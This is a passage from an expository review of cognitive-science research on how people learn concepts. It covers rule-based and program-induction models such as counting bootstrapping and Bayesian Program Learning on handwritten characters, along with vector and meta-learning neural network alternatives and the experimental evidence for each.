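| First language, with no preference for short rules | 77% | 2,825 |
| Similarity to remembered sets | 55% | 7,338 |

The largest differences are at the bottom. People behaved much more like a learner who combines features into rules and prefers short rules than like one who compares new sets with old ones. The researchers tested only one similarity model, and others might have matched people better.

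The choice of operations made less difference. The language with all five operations did significantly better than NAND, but not significantly better than "and", "or" and "not" alone. Two other languages, which allowed only certain arrangements of "and", "or" and "not", did about as well as the best one. When the researchers repeated the analysis, the ranking of the top four languages changed. The data therefore count against a minimal set of operations but do not identify the correct set.

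The results for "if and only if" refine the earlier finding about exclusive "or". With only "and", "or" and "not", the shortest way to write "circle or blue but not both" is "(circle or blue) and not (circle and blue)", which takes four operations. If the language also has "if and only if", the concept takes only two, because it is the negation of "circle if and only if blue". Adding "if and only if" made the most difference for concepts of this kind. This suggests exclusive "or" is harder for people than ordinary "or", but not as hard as four operations would imply.

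Many of the other concepts depend on relations between objects, such as "there is another object with the same shape". For these, the researchers tested 16 combinations of added operations like "there exists" and "for all". The best language had both of these, plus an operation for "at most one". It explained 66 percent of the variation in answers across all the concepts, compared with 58 percent for the best of the simple languages in the first table. Adding operations that range over properties, as in "there is some colour that they all share", made the predictions worse in every combination. People can understand that phrase, so the finding is about what they readily guess from examples, not what they are able to think.

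The best-fitting model was far from an ideal learner. It treated about half of the data as noise, and an example from ten objects back counted only about a tenth as much as a recent one. Many participants never learned the harder concepts and seem to have settled for simpler ones that were nearly right. Someone might learn "blue" when the concept was "blue and the same shape as another object". The model also passes through simple approximations like this before reaching a complicated rule, so some of these errors are reasonable given the evidence.

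Averages also hide how individuals learn. Many participants made mistakes until they suddenly got the rule, and answered almost perfectly after that. Because they got the rule at different times, the average improved gradually. The model's probabilities describe the spread of answers across the group, and the experiment cannot show whether each person considers one rule at a time or several.

### How children learn to count

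Counting is a harder case for the theory, because children seem to acquire a whole system of concepts at once. Many can recite the number words up to "six" or higher before they know what the words mean. A child who understands only "one" and "two" can hand over one or two toys on request, but grabs a handful when asked for three. Children spend about a year learning the first three or four number words individually. Then, at around three and a half, they suddenly understand how counting gives the meaning of every number word they can recite.

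Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, modelled this change as learning a program. The learner hears number words together with sets of objects. It can recognise sets of one, two and three, remove an object from a set, move to the next word in the counting list, and use a function within its own definition. From these operations it can build a counting procedure, which looks roughly like this:

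```
(define how-many
  (lambda (S)
    (if (singleton? S)
        "one"
        (next (how-many
          (set-difference S (select S)))))))
```

Given three ducks, the program sets one aside and counts the other two. To count those, it sets another aside, leaving one duck, which it labels "one". It then moves one word along the list of number words for each duck it set aside, reaching "three".

A program that stores the first few number words separately is simpler at first and works for small sets. But it needs another clause for each new word, while the counting procedure stays the same length however long the list is. As evidence about larger sets builds up, the counting procedure becomes more probable than the alternatives and gives meanings to all the remaining words at once. The model goes through the same broad stages as children, including the sudden change at the end. If children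 only linked words with sets they had seen, we would expect them to keep learning the words gradually.

The model is a version of psychologist Susan Carey's theory of "bootstrapping". On her account, children notice that moving one word along the counting list goes with adding one object, and extend this pattern to the words they don't yet understand. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, objected that the pattern doesn't single out the ordinary numbers. A child could just as consistently conclude that the numbers start again after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. To rule this out, the child would already need to know how "next number" works, and Rips and colleagues argued that a child who knew this wouldn't need the bootstrap.

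Piantadosi and colleagues replied that their model can learn a counting system that starts again from the beginning if the examples support it. It learns ordinary counting because the examples favour it or, when they fit both systems, because ordinary counting has the shorter program. A child therefore doesn't need a rule that forbids the alternatives.

This answers the objection that children must have excluded every other system beforehand. It explains less well where number concepts come from. What counts as a short program depends on the primitives, and these primitives suit counting very well. Some are plausible for a three-year-old, who can already recite the count list and take a toy from a pile. But the learner also starts with the ability to define a function in terms of itself, and much of the result depends on that ability.

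In *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013) accept that the model can learn to match the words "one" to "ten" with sets of the right size, and that it reorganises its procedures roughly as children do. They question whether this is bootstrapping in Carey's sense. If bootstrapping must produce concepts the learner could not express before, the model does not bootstrap, because its language could express the counting procedure from the start.

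Number knowledge can also be represented in more than one way. Children can say how many toys there are, check whether there are three, and hand over three on request. In the model, the first ability is basic, but Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence doesn't favour it over the other two.

### Visual concepts with variables

Counting uses the same steps for any set of objects. Some visual concepts are similarly general, because they depend on how an object's parts are related, not on what the parts are. Even seven-month-old babies can pick up patterns like this. In a 1999 study by Gary Marcus and colleagues, babies who had heard sequences such as "ga ti ga" recognised the same ABA pattern in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo". A program can represent this pattern by storing the first syllable under a name, called a variable, and using it again as the third.

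Overlan, Jacobs and Piantadosi (2017), in *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, tested adults on patterns of this kind. They showed 120 people three examples of a concept and asked which of 24 other objects belonged to it. Each object was built from five possible parts. There were four concepts, with 30 people assigned to each:

- ABA: the outer parts match and the middle one differs.
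- xBB: a particular part comes first, followed by two matching parts.
- ABC: all three parts differ.
- Ring: four matching parts surround a different one.

In the researchers' model, a concept is a program that generates objects at random. For ABA, the program picks and stores two different parts, then outputs the first, the second and the first again. With five parts to choose from, it can make 20 objects, each with a probability of 1/20. A simpler program that allows the middle part to match the others can make 25, each with a probability of 1/25. ABA examples are therefore more probable under the first program, but the simplicity prior favours the second. The model gives some weight to both, so it correctly predicts that people will accept three identical parts more readily than objects whose outer parts differ.

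The researchers compared the program model with two models based on similarity. One counted the parts that would have to change to turn one object into another, and the other compared the objects' images using AlexNet, an image-recognition neural network. The program model matched people's answers best for all four concepts, with most correlations above 0.9. The models differed most clearly on objects with the right pattern but unfamiliar parts. After three ABA examples built from the parts a, d and e, about half of the participants accepted b–c–b, which the similarity models rated unlikely. Few accepted d–e–a, which has familiar parts in the wrong pattern, though those models rated it highly.

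The program model had some advantages in this comparison. The researchers gave it operations that suited the task and fitted four of its settings to the participants' answers, while the similarity models had one fitted setting each and no way to represent that two parts match. The results are good evidence that people notice when two parts match, but weaker evidence that they store this relation as a program.

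Comparing the model with a variant suggests that variables add little or nothing to a concept's difficulty. In the variant, storing a part in a variable was optional and made a program longer. After seeing ABC examples, the variant therefore ranked the program that picks any three parts above the one that makes all three different, which has to store them. People instead gave low ratings to objects with repeated parts, as the original model did. Every program in the original model stores its parts, so storage never puts one program at a disadvantage.

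People followed the size principle less strictly than the model did, though. The xBB examples also fit the wider pattern ABB, in which any part can come first. With five parts, xBB covers 4 objects and ABB covers 20, so three examples favour xBB by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5, or 125. The model predicted that people would almost completely reject ABB objects that began with a different part. People rated these objects lower than the xBB objects, but were much more willing to accept them than the model predicted.

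### Longer procedures and hypotheses in words

As programs get longer, it becomes harder to explain how anyone finds the right one. Joshua Rule and colleagues studied this in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (2024), using rules that turn one list of numbers into another, such as by reversing it or removing repeated numbers. In their model, the learner searches for a series of useful changes to a program instead of assembling it symbol by symbol. The learner might first memorise the examples, then put a variable in place of something they have in common.

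Piriyakulkij and colleagues' model predicted which rules people find difficult better than this specialised system did. They also compared how accuracy changed from one example to the next on 100 of the rules, and their model matched people best on 70. The rest were about equally split between Rule's system and a version of their own model that considered all the examples together. That version also predicted the difficulty of the rules less well, which fits the idea that people revise their hypotheses as each example arrives.

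*Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) points out a weakness in most of these studies. Researchers often test a model on concepts generated from its own grammar, so they study only concepts that are easy to express in that grammar. Johnson and colleagues instead used 40 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the AI researcher François Chollet designed without a fixed grammar. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. The 95 participants tried ten puzzles each, with three attempts per puzzle, and average accuracy was 84 percent.

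Participants also described their solutions in words. Puzzles with longer descriptions tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.50. This fits the idea that people find a rule harder when it takes longer to express, and description length here doesn't depend on a language chosen by the researchers. But a puzzle that is hard for some other reason might also take more words to explain.

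In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), Kevin Ellis used English sentences as hypotheses about a concept. A language model proposes the sentences, and Bayesian inference weighs them using a prior estimated from human judgements. The method predicted people's answers for concepts involving numbers and sets of objects. Piriyakulkij and colleagues later combined the English descriptions with code.

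In the wudsy experiment, Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants what the word meant. People learning "the only tallest object" and people learning "one of the tallest objects" both wrote "tallest", which is too vague to serve as the rule because the two concepts give different answers when objects tie for tallest. The researchers took this as a sign that people did not represent the concepts in ordinary language. It is some evidence for that, but participants may have had a more exact sentence in mind than the one they wrote down.

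### Order and reuse

The experiment with 30, 31 and 33 showed that the order of examples can change which concept people settle on. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024), Bonan Zhao, Christopher Lucas and Neil Bramley linked such effects to the reuse of concepts. The learner in their model has limited time to search, but it can store what it finds and reuse it in later concepts. This lets it build a more complicated rule on top of a simple one it has already learned. If the complicated examples come first, it may settle for a rule that explains only some of them, and then use that mistaken rule to interpret later examples.

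Four experiments with a total of 570 people found strong order effects of this kind. People who saw the simpler examples first were more likely to discover the full rule than people who saw the same examples in the opposite order. An ideal learner would reach the same conclusion in either order. The experiments therefore support the idea that people construct concepts from stored parts, and are evidence against the idea that they compare all possible programs.

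A learner who stores parts must also decide which ones to keep. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, using puzzles in which people build black-and-white patterns from a few basic shapes. Players can add, subtract, overlap, reflect or invert patterns, and save anything they make as a "helper" for later puzzles.

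Each of the two experiments had 30 people. In the first, each new pattern extended an earlier one, so saving past solutions was useful. In the second, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden part. None of the four was a convenient starting point for the others, so players did best if they saved the shared part itself.

Nearly everyone saved helpers, which shortened their solutions. People needed about four steps per pattern in the first experiment and four and a half in the second, compared with roughly nine using only the basic shapes. Their solutions stayed about the same length even as the patterns became more complicated.

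The researchers then measured how much the most commonly saved helpers would shorten the solutions to the whole series, including patterns people had not yet seen. For example, a helper with five parts that appears in four solutions would save 20 parts. They compared people with the language model GPT-5.2 and with a model based on DreamCoder, which saves whatever would have shortened past solutions the most. In the first experiment, people and the DreamCoder-style model both came close to the best possible choices. In the second, people did so again, but both models saved less useful helpers.

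Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose helpers partly by anticipating future tasks. But they did not build a model that does this, so their evidence is that the alternatives they tried failed. They also pooled all participants' helpers and kept the most common ones, which removes individual mistakes and could make the pooled choices better than a typical person's.

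## What does learning a written character from one example show?

Researchers invented most of the rules and patterns in the experiments above, and the objects had only a few features. Written characters are closer to real life, because people learn them outside the laboratory and everyone draws them slightly differently. Someone who sees a new character once can often recognise it again or copy it. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) used characters to test a model called Bayesian Program Learning (BPL). Given an image of a character, BPL infers a program that could have drawn it.

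### The characters and the model

The researchers took 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets on the website Omniglot. Some alphabets are real, such as Hebrew and Korean, and others are fictional, such as one from the TV series *Futurama*. People recruited online copied the characters with a mouse or trackpad. The dataset, also called Omniglot, contains 20 drawings of each character, and for each drawing it includes both the finished image and the movements that made it. BPL learned from 30 of the alphabets, and the researchers kept the other 20 for testing.

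In BPL, a stroke is everything the pen draws between touching the page and lifting off. A stroke consists of one or more sub-strokes, which are simpler movements separated by brief pauses. To invent a character, the model makes a series of random choices:

1. It picks the number of strokes, and the number of sub-strokes in each.
2. It picks each sub-stroke from a library of about 1,250 basic movements. Each choice depends on the one before, so that common sequences such as right angles are more likely.
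3. It picks the exact shape and size of each sub-stroke.
4. It picks where each stroke begins: at a position of its own, at the start or end of an earlier stroke, or somewhere along an earlier stroke.

The result is itself a program, which produces a slightly different drawing each time it runs. A simplified program for a capital T might look like this:

```
(define draw-T
  (lambda ()
    (let* ((bar (wobble horizontal-line))
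           (stem (wobble vertical-line)))
      (ink bar (start-along bar 0.5 stem)))))
```

The function `wobble` varies a movement at random, as an unsteady hand would, and `start-along` places the stem halfway along the bar. The real model also varies the size and position of the whole character, and adds blur and stray pixels to the image. The probability of a program together with M drawings and their images is

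P(program) × ∏ P(drawing m | program) × P(image m | drawing m)

where the product runs over the drawings from 1 to M.

The model learns the probabilities behind these choices from the 30 alphabets. The library, for example, summarises about 55,000 recorded sub-strokes. The model also learns that first strokes tend to start near the top left, that about half of strokes begin along an earlier one, and how much drawings of the same character usually differ. Lake and colleagues call this "learning to learn", because experience with old characters makes new ones easier to learn.

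During the tests, BPL receives only images, so it has to infer the pen movements that produced them. The researchers found that a general search by random edits was slow and tended to get stuck. They instead wrote a procedure that thins the lines to a width of one pixel and traces up to 150 possible pen routes along them, favouring routes without sharp turns. The procedure then scores the resulting programs and refines the best ones. This works well for line drawings, but it doesn't explain how people search for other kinds of programs.

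### Recognising a character

In the first task, people saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. The 40 participants did one trial for each of ten alphabets and were wrong 4.5 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for random guessing. They answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy, so they might have done better with more care.

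BPL finds the five best programs for the example and adjusts each one to fit the new image as closely as possible. Roughly, it calculates

P(new image | example) ≈ Σ wₖ × max P(new image | drawing) × P(drawing | program k)

where wₖ is the weight of program k and the maximum is over all the ways of running that program. A program scores well if a small, normal amount of variation would turn the example into the new image. BPL was wrong 3.3 percent of the time.

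The neural networks of the time made more errors. A standard convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns all over an image, was wrong 13.5 percent of the time. A "Siamese" network, trained to judge whether two images show the same character, was wrong 8.0 percent of the time. The gap was wider when the models learned from only five alphabets, which is closer to most people's experience, with error rates of about 4 percent for BPL and 23 percent for the convolutional network. However, BPL had learned from recordings of pen movements and the networks only from images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the advantage of representing characters as programs.

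### Can judges tell the drawings apart?

In the other four tasks, people and BPL both drew characters, and judges recruited online tried to identify the computer's work. Lake and colleagues call these comparisons "visual Turing tests". A judge who can't tell the difference will be right half the time, so 50 percent is the best possible result for the model.

In the simplest test, people and BPL each saw one example of a character and drew new examples of it. Judges then compared nine drawings by people with nine by BPL, and correctly identified BPL's set 52 percent of the time. Only 3 of the 48 judges did reliably better than chance. The researchers had removed some obvious clues by matching the sizes of the drawings and using the same digital ink for both. They had also adjusted BPL to use a wider range of its candidate programs, because it would otherwise have relied almost entirely on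 the best one.

Another test looked at how BPL divides a character into strokes. Judges watched two films of the same character being drawn, one by a person and one by BPL, with the ink changing colour at each new stroke. They identified BPL 59 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when the researchers randomised the order and direction of its strokes. Judges evidently have some idea of how people write, but this doesn't show that they use it to recognise letters.

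The remaining tests required inventing new characters. In one, people and BPL saw ten characters from an unfamiliar alphabet and invented another that could belong to it. For this test, BPL was extended so that it tends to reuse whole strokes from the examples. Judges trying to tell BPL's characters from people's were right 49 percent of the time, but this average hides differences between judges. Of the 35 judges, 8 were reliably better than chance and 10 were reliably worse, so about half noticed some difference, though many of them mistook which characters were BPL's.

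The test also did not measure style. Judges were still right 49 percent of the time when the researchers matched BPL's characters with the wrong alphabets, but 68 percent of the time when the computer only redrew the examples. So BPL passed because its characters looked new and plausible, whether or not they suited the alphabet. In a separate comparison, though, BPL captured an alphabet's style about as well as people did.

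In the last test, people and BPL invented characters without an alphabet to follow. Judges identified the basic version of BPL 57 percent of the time, and a version that reused strokes from known characters 51 percent of the time. In both tests of invention, people had three seconds to draw each character, because elaborate designs would have revealed that a person drew them. The results therefore apply to quick, simple drawings.

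### Removing parts of the model

Lake and colleagues also tested three altered versions of BPL. One drew each character as a single continuous curve instead of building it from separate strokes. Another hadn't learned which strokes are common or how they connect. A third allowed three times the usual variation between drawings of the same character. The table shows error rates for recognition and, for the other tasks, how often judges identified the computer's drawings.

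| Task | Full model | Single curve | No learned strokes | Too much variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a character | 3.3% | 14.0% | 3.5% | 11.0% |
| Drawing new examples | 52% | 65% | 54% | 80% |
| Drawing stroke by stroke | 59% | – | 63% | – |
| Inventing for an alphabet | 49% | – | 69% | – |
| Inventing freely | 57% | 68% | 64% | – |

We learn more about the theory from these comparisons than from comparing the model with neural networks, because these keep most of the model the same. Building characters from separate parts helped in every task where the researchers tested it. Information about which strokes are common mattered when the model had to invent a new character, but it made almost no difference to recognising or redrawing one, probably because the image already shows where the strokes are.

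The judges' scores are weaker evidence about how people represent characters. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning* (Zou and Kurtz, 2024) describes a model that has no strokes and learns nothing from other alphabets. It treats the ink as a cloud of points, divides the cloud into up to ten overlapping blobs, and generates variations on them. A small neural network blends these variations, and a final step thins the result into lines. Twenty judges correctly identified the model's drawings only 52 percent of the time, averaged over three tasks like those above, so drawings can fool judges without coming from a program for moving a pen. But when the model had to recognise a character among 20 from the same alphabet, it was wrong 29 percent of the time. Building one model that both recognises characters and draws them convincingly is harder.

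### What later neural networks achieved

*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed three years of further work. Neural networks had become much better at recognition, but many researchers had made the task easier by choosing the 20 characters from different alphabets and creating extra training characters by rotating existing ones. One popular method, the prototypical network, had an error rate of 4.0 percent on this easier task and 13.7 percent on the original, rising to about 30 percent when it had only five alphabets to learn from.

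Another network, ARC, had an error rate of 1.5 percent on the original task, better than both BPL and the human participants. It needed four times as many training characters, as well as stretched and shifted copies of the images. So by 2019 a network could recognise characters more accurately than BPL without a program for drawing them, but BPL still needed much less training data. Nobody had tested a new model on all five tasks. Zou and Kurtz now describe neural networks as close to optimal at recognising a character from one example.

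Progress on drawing is harder to measure, because later studies have mostly used other tests. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) compared people's drawings with those of diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing random noise. The diffusion models came closer to people than earlier kinds of network, but a gap remained. *Latent Representation Matters* (2024) found that the size of this gap depends on how a model compresses images before it generates new ones. It scored drawings without human judges, by how reliably a classifier recognised them and how much they differed from the original example. Both papers tested specialised networks, so the results don't show how well today's general-purpose AI models would do.

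*Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (Feinman and Lake, 2020) combines the two approaches. BPL chooses each stroke mostly independently of the others, except for where it begins, so the characters it generates can lack the structure of real ones. Feinman and Lake's model is also a program that draws one stroke at a time, but it uses neural networks to choose the strokes. After each stroke, a network processes the drawing so far before the program continues or stops. The researchers tried the model on four of the five tasks, and its recognition error rate was 5.7 percent, but they didn't show its drawings to judges. The model's success suggests that a concept could have the overall structure of a program while some of its parts work differently.

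### Figures that grow

Experience of writing may help people work out how someone drew a letter. Lake and Piantadosi (2019), in *People infer recursive visual concepts from just a few examples*, asked whether people can also infer a process they have never carried out. They showed participants "alien crystals" that grow in stages, each of which applies the same rule to the result of the last. One rule replaces a line with a bent chain of five lines, and only the middle one can grow again.

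In the first experiment, 30 people chose which of six images showed what a crystal would look like after more growth. They were right about 65 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. They did about as well when they saw only the starting line and a later stage as when they also saw the stage in between. A neural network trained on photographs was right only 4 percent of the time when it chose the image most similar to the last example. A program model that couldn't apply a rule to its own output reached 30 percent.

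The full program model was always right if it searched long enough. When the researchers shortened the search to match people's average accuracy, the model partly predicted which crystals people found difficult, with a correlation of 0.58. But people may have used a shortcut, such as looking for the image that contained a small copy of the crystal they had just seen.

In a second experiment, this shortcut was less useful because people had to produce the next stage themselves by clicking on the lines that should grow. People who had seen every earlier stage got the whole figure exactly right 60 percent of the time, sometimes after dozens of decisions, compared with 24 percent for people who had seen only the starting line and the latest stage. Clicking every line would have done about as well as the second group, because it was the right answer for 3 of the 13 figures. The model also failed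 to predict which figures people would find difficult to draw, while the number of clicks required predicted this fairly well. People can therefore infer a repeated process from its results, but a single result was often not enough for them to continue the process correctly.

### Alien figures

Real objects combine their parts in different ways. A bicycle has particular parts in a fixed arrangement, vehicles have wheels but otherwise vary widely, and a pair can be two of anything. In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2023) tested all three kinds of concept with "alien figures" made of up to three angular shapes. People saw between one and six examples of a concept and judged which other figures belonged to it.

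The program model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.90 with the judgements of 77 people. Without variables, which let a program require two copies of any shape, the correlation fell to 0.84. Without concepts based on a defining part, it fell to 0.81. A model that compared figures using a written list of their shapes, connections and orientation also reached 0.81, but one that compared images using a neural network reached only 0.58. The researchers fitted the models' settings to people's judgements, so these correlations measure how well each model can describe the judgements, not how well it would predict new ones. The result for the list shows that comparing examples can work quite well once someone has identified the relevant parts.

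People often ignored evidence that would normally matter in the program model. After seeing several examples that all faced the same way, they still accepted rotated versions. Under the size principle, the repeated orientation should have favoured a narrower concept. The model could match people only if it started with a very strong assumption that orientation doesn't matter. This may be a sensible assumption to bring from everyday life, where turning a cup on its side doesn't stop it being a cup.

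In a second experiment, people built new figures themselves. If they had seen a figure in three of its four possible orientations, they tended to produce the fourth. If three examples had each used a different shape, they tended to use the missing shape. They completed the pattern in 59 percent of the trials where they could. The program model generates each new example independently, so it does not favor the missing one. When people produce an example, they may consider which one would be most useful or interesting, as well as which ones fit the concept.

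Zhou and colleagues then trained a model that combines a program with neural networks on both people's figures and artificial data. It predicted new figures better than the pure program model did. Some of the improvement came from artificial examples designed to teach it to complete patterns, a habit the researchers had already identified.

### Is handwriting a special case?

A written letter is the result of a sequence of movements, so when BPL represents a letter as a program for moving a pen, it describes how the letter was made. The recordings in Omniglot supply the right building blocks for these programs. Lake and colleagues also cite evidence that people infer writing movements when they look at letters, and suggest that brain areas involved in planning movement may contribute. If so, the program for a letter may be partly a plan for moving the hand, and most concepts don't involve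 such a plan.

Researchers who work on these models acknowledge the problem. Lake and Piantadosi describe programs for drawing characters as "unusually concrete and embodied" and not representative of programs in general. Feinman and Lake suggest that less structured neural networks may suit concepts whose examples have less obvious causes. Parab says that a working model of concept learning is easier to build if it covers only a particular class of concepts.

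The crystals and alien figures reduce the worry that the results depend on knowing how to write. However, the researchers made both with programs, so there was always a program to find. The crystals even came from the same grammar that the model used to learn them, the weakness Johnson and colleagues identified in earlier studies. People's success shows they can discover such structure when it exists, but natural categories may not have it.

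Lake and colleagues hoped to extend their approach first to gestures, dance moves and spoken words, which people also produce with their bodies. They had already found that a model with reusable parts and learned priors could capture some of the ways English speakers learn Japanese words. That model didn't represent how the mouth produces speech, so reusable parts can help even without a program for the underlying movements.

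They also suggested that more sophisticated programs could represent tools, vehicles and furniture by their parts and what those parts are for. This is plausible for CHAIR, because a program could attach legs and a back to a seat. It is less clear for FURNITURE, since lamps and wardrobes share few parts and are grouped together mainly by how people use them. JUSTICE is even less like a handwritten character. Fair verdicts and fair wages have no shared shape, people disagree about which examples count, and a model has no equivalent of pen recordings from which to learn the basic parts.

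## Could vectors or neural networks explain the same evidence?

Steven Piantadosi helped build several of the program models described so far, including those of counting, invented words and growing crystals. In 2024, he, Muller and other colleagues proposed in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* that a concept is instead a point in a space with perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions.

A vector is an ordered list of numbers that gives the position of a point. For example, (4, 3) is the point four steps across and three steps up. The vector for DOG would have far more numbers, and no single number would have to stand for barking or fur. Its meaning would depend on its position relative to other vectors and on the computations the mind runs on it.

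### Similarity and typicality

Roger Shepard, who devised the six types of category with Hovland and Jenkins, also pioneered a way to work out such a space from people's judgements. His method places items on a map so that the ones people find similar are close together. Given only ratings of how similar pairs of colours look, it arranges the colours in a circle, like a colour wheel.

Distance between vectors gives a simple explanation of typicality. People agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, and in a vector model ROBIN can lie closer to BIRD than GOOSE does. People also find some even numbers more typical than others, although they know exactly which numbers are even. Uncertainty about the rule can't explain this, so it favours vectors.

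Vectors also allow fast learning. In the lecture *Vector representations of words and concepts* (2023), Dehaene describes a theory of how people or machines could learn a new visual concept from a few images. If they already have a well-organised space of images, they can average the vectors of the examples to get a prototype, then assign each new image to the nearest prototype. A single example can serve as a prototype, so learning from one example is not in itself evidence for programs.

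The direction from one vector to another can also carry information. In some language models, the step from "car" to "cars" is about the same as the step from "apple" to "apples", so adding the first step to the vector for "apple" gives a vector close to the one for "apples". Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that this way of completing analogies has known flaws and that other geometric models match people's analogies better.

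### How vectors can represent structure

To represent a thought like "cats chase dogs", the mind needs more than similarity. It also needs some way to record which animal is doing the chasing, which researchers call binding. Adding the vectors for the three words doesn't record this, because "dogs chase cats" gives the same total.

One method is to multiply the matching numbers in two vectors. Suppose VIRGINIA is (2, 3) and WASHINGTON is (5, 4). Their product, (10, 12), can represent the fact that George Washington was born in Virginia. To find out where he was born, we divide (10, 12) by (5, 4) and get (2, 3), which is VIRGINIA.

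A single vector can hold several such facts if we add them together:

y = (VIRGINIA ⊙ WASHINGTON) + (TEXAS ⊙ JOHNSON)

Here ⊙ means multiplying the numbers in the same position in two vectors. Dividing y by JOHNSON gives TEXAS plus some noise from the fact about Washington. With only two numbers per vector, the noise could easily hide the answer, but with thousands of random numbers it hardly matters. Suppose each vector consists of 10,000 numbers, each randomly set to 1 or −1. We can measure how well two vectors match by applying ⊙ and adding up the results. The vector we get from dividing y by JOHNSON will score about 10,000 against TEXAS, but usually between −300 and 300 against any other state.

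The same method can bind CATS to the role of chaser and DOGS to the role of chased. Researchers have used operations like these to build lists, trees, logic and complete programming languages out of vectors.

However, binding of this kind usually relies on random vectors, which would make DOG no more similar to WOLF than to CARBURETOR. The vectors in language models capture similarity much better, but they aren't random. The two main arguments for vectors therefore rest on different kinds of vector. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that the mind might store one vector for each concept and transform it differently for each task, but they leave the details to future work.

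### One system can mirror another

Piantadosi and colleagues explain how vectors could carry out a program using an idea called Church encoding, named after the same logician as the programming language. It means using the operations of one system to reproduce those of another. For example, a computer that can only handle whole numbers can still work with fractions if it stores each one as a pair. To add (a, b) and (c, d), it calculates

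(a × d + c × b, b × d)

A half plus a third is then (1, 2) plus (1, 3), which gives (5, 6), or five sixths. The 5 is the top of the fraction only because of how the rules for adding and multiplying use it.

Many concepts may get their meaning from their roles in relation to other concepts. We understand POSTAGE STAMP largely through its connections to letters, delivery and payment. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models probably capture important parts of meaning for the same reason. This is close to Goodman and colleagues' view that a concept's links to other concepts are part of its meaning.

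A system of vectors could therefore run the eye-colour program from the first section. For this reason, Piantadosi and colleagues present vectors as a way to unify earlier theories, including symbolic ones, rather than replace them. They also say their claim is about how the mind represents and processes concepts, and that the numbers in a vector need not correspond directly to neurons.

Showing that vectors could represent every kind of concept doesn't show that the mind uses them. The same problem applies to programs, which can express any computation. Piantadosi and colleagues list what evidence could distinguish vectors from the alternatives as an open question.

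### Networks that practise learning

A second challenge comes from neural networks that develop their own vectors through training. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not be good models of the mind because they lacked the systematicity of human thought. In a standard test of systematicity, a network that has learned "walk twice" and "jump" must work out "jump twice". *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reports that an ordinary network was wrong 99 percent of the time.

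Lake and Baroni reduced the error rate to 0.2 percent with the same type of network by training it differently. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones.

They also compared a network with 25 people on an invented language. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Other words acted like functions. For example, "dax fep" meant three red circles, and "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green. "Kiki" swapped whatever came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red. Participants studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then interpreted 10 new instructions. One of the hardest kinds combined two functions, as in "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which meant blue, green, red, green.

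People gave exactly the right answer 80.7 percent of the time, and 72.5 percent of the time when the correct answer was longer than any they had studied. In about a quarter of their errors, they gave each word one circle, as if "fep" were another colour.

The network practised on 100,000 problems, each with its own randomly generated rules. The researchers then stopped changing its connections and gave it the same 14 examples as the participants. Its answers were right 82.4 percent of the time, and 77.8 percent when the answers were longer than the examples. It also partly predicted which instructions people found difficult, with a correlation of 0.79.

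The researchers had included human-like errors in the network's training, at about the rates they had observed in people. The table shows how much this mattered by giving the log-likelihood of people's answers under each model. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Correct rules, with human-like errors | −357 |
| Network trained with human-like errors | −358 |
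| Network trained only on correct answers | −497 |
| Correct rules, with random errors | −539 |
| Network without meta-learning | −1,265 |

Adding human-like errors greatly improved both the symbolic model and the network, and the improved versions performed almost equally well, so we can't tell from this result whether people use rules or something more like the network. But the network had the harder task, because it had to work out the language from the examples, while the researchers gave the symbolic model the correct rules.

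The network did better than the symbolic model in a second experiment, in which 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples. This time the network had trained on other participants' guesses, which the symbolic model could not learn from in the same way.

The network's abilities also depended on its training data. Similar networks failed completely on other tests that required longer answers or more complex sentences than their training did.

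### Copying a Bayesian learner into a network

Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, used meta-learning to give a network the learning biases of a particular program model, Rational Rules. They generated 10,000 concepts from the model's grammar, most of them with short rules, and trained the network to learn them.

They then gave the network Medin and Schaffer's nine objects. Its judgements accounted for 95 percent of the variation in people's judgements, compared with 98 percent for Rational Rules. The same network without the practice accounted for none of the variation, because it gave every object the same rating.

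The network did much worse when the rule was that an object's last two features had to match. This rule is long in the Rational Rules grammar because it has to list both ways of matching, so the network's training had included few rules like it. The network learned to classify the original eight objects almost perfectly, but it generally classified new objects in the opposite way from people. When the last two features of a new object matched, people put it in the category about 65 percent of the time, while the network did so 14 to 38 percent of the time.

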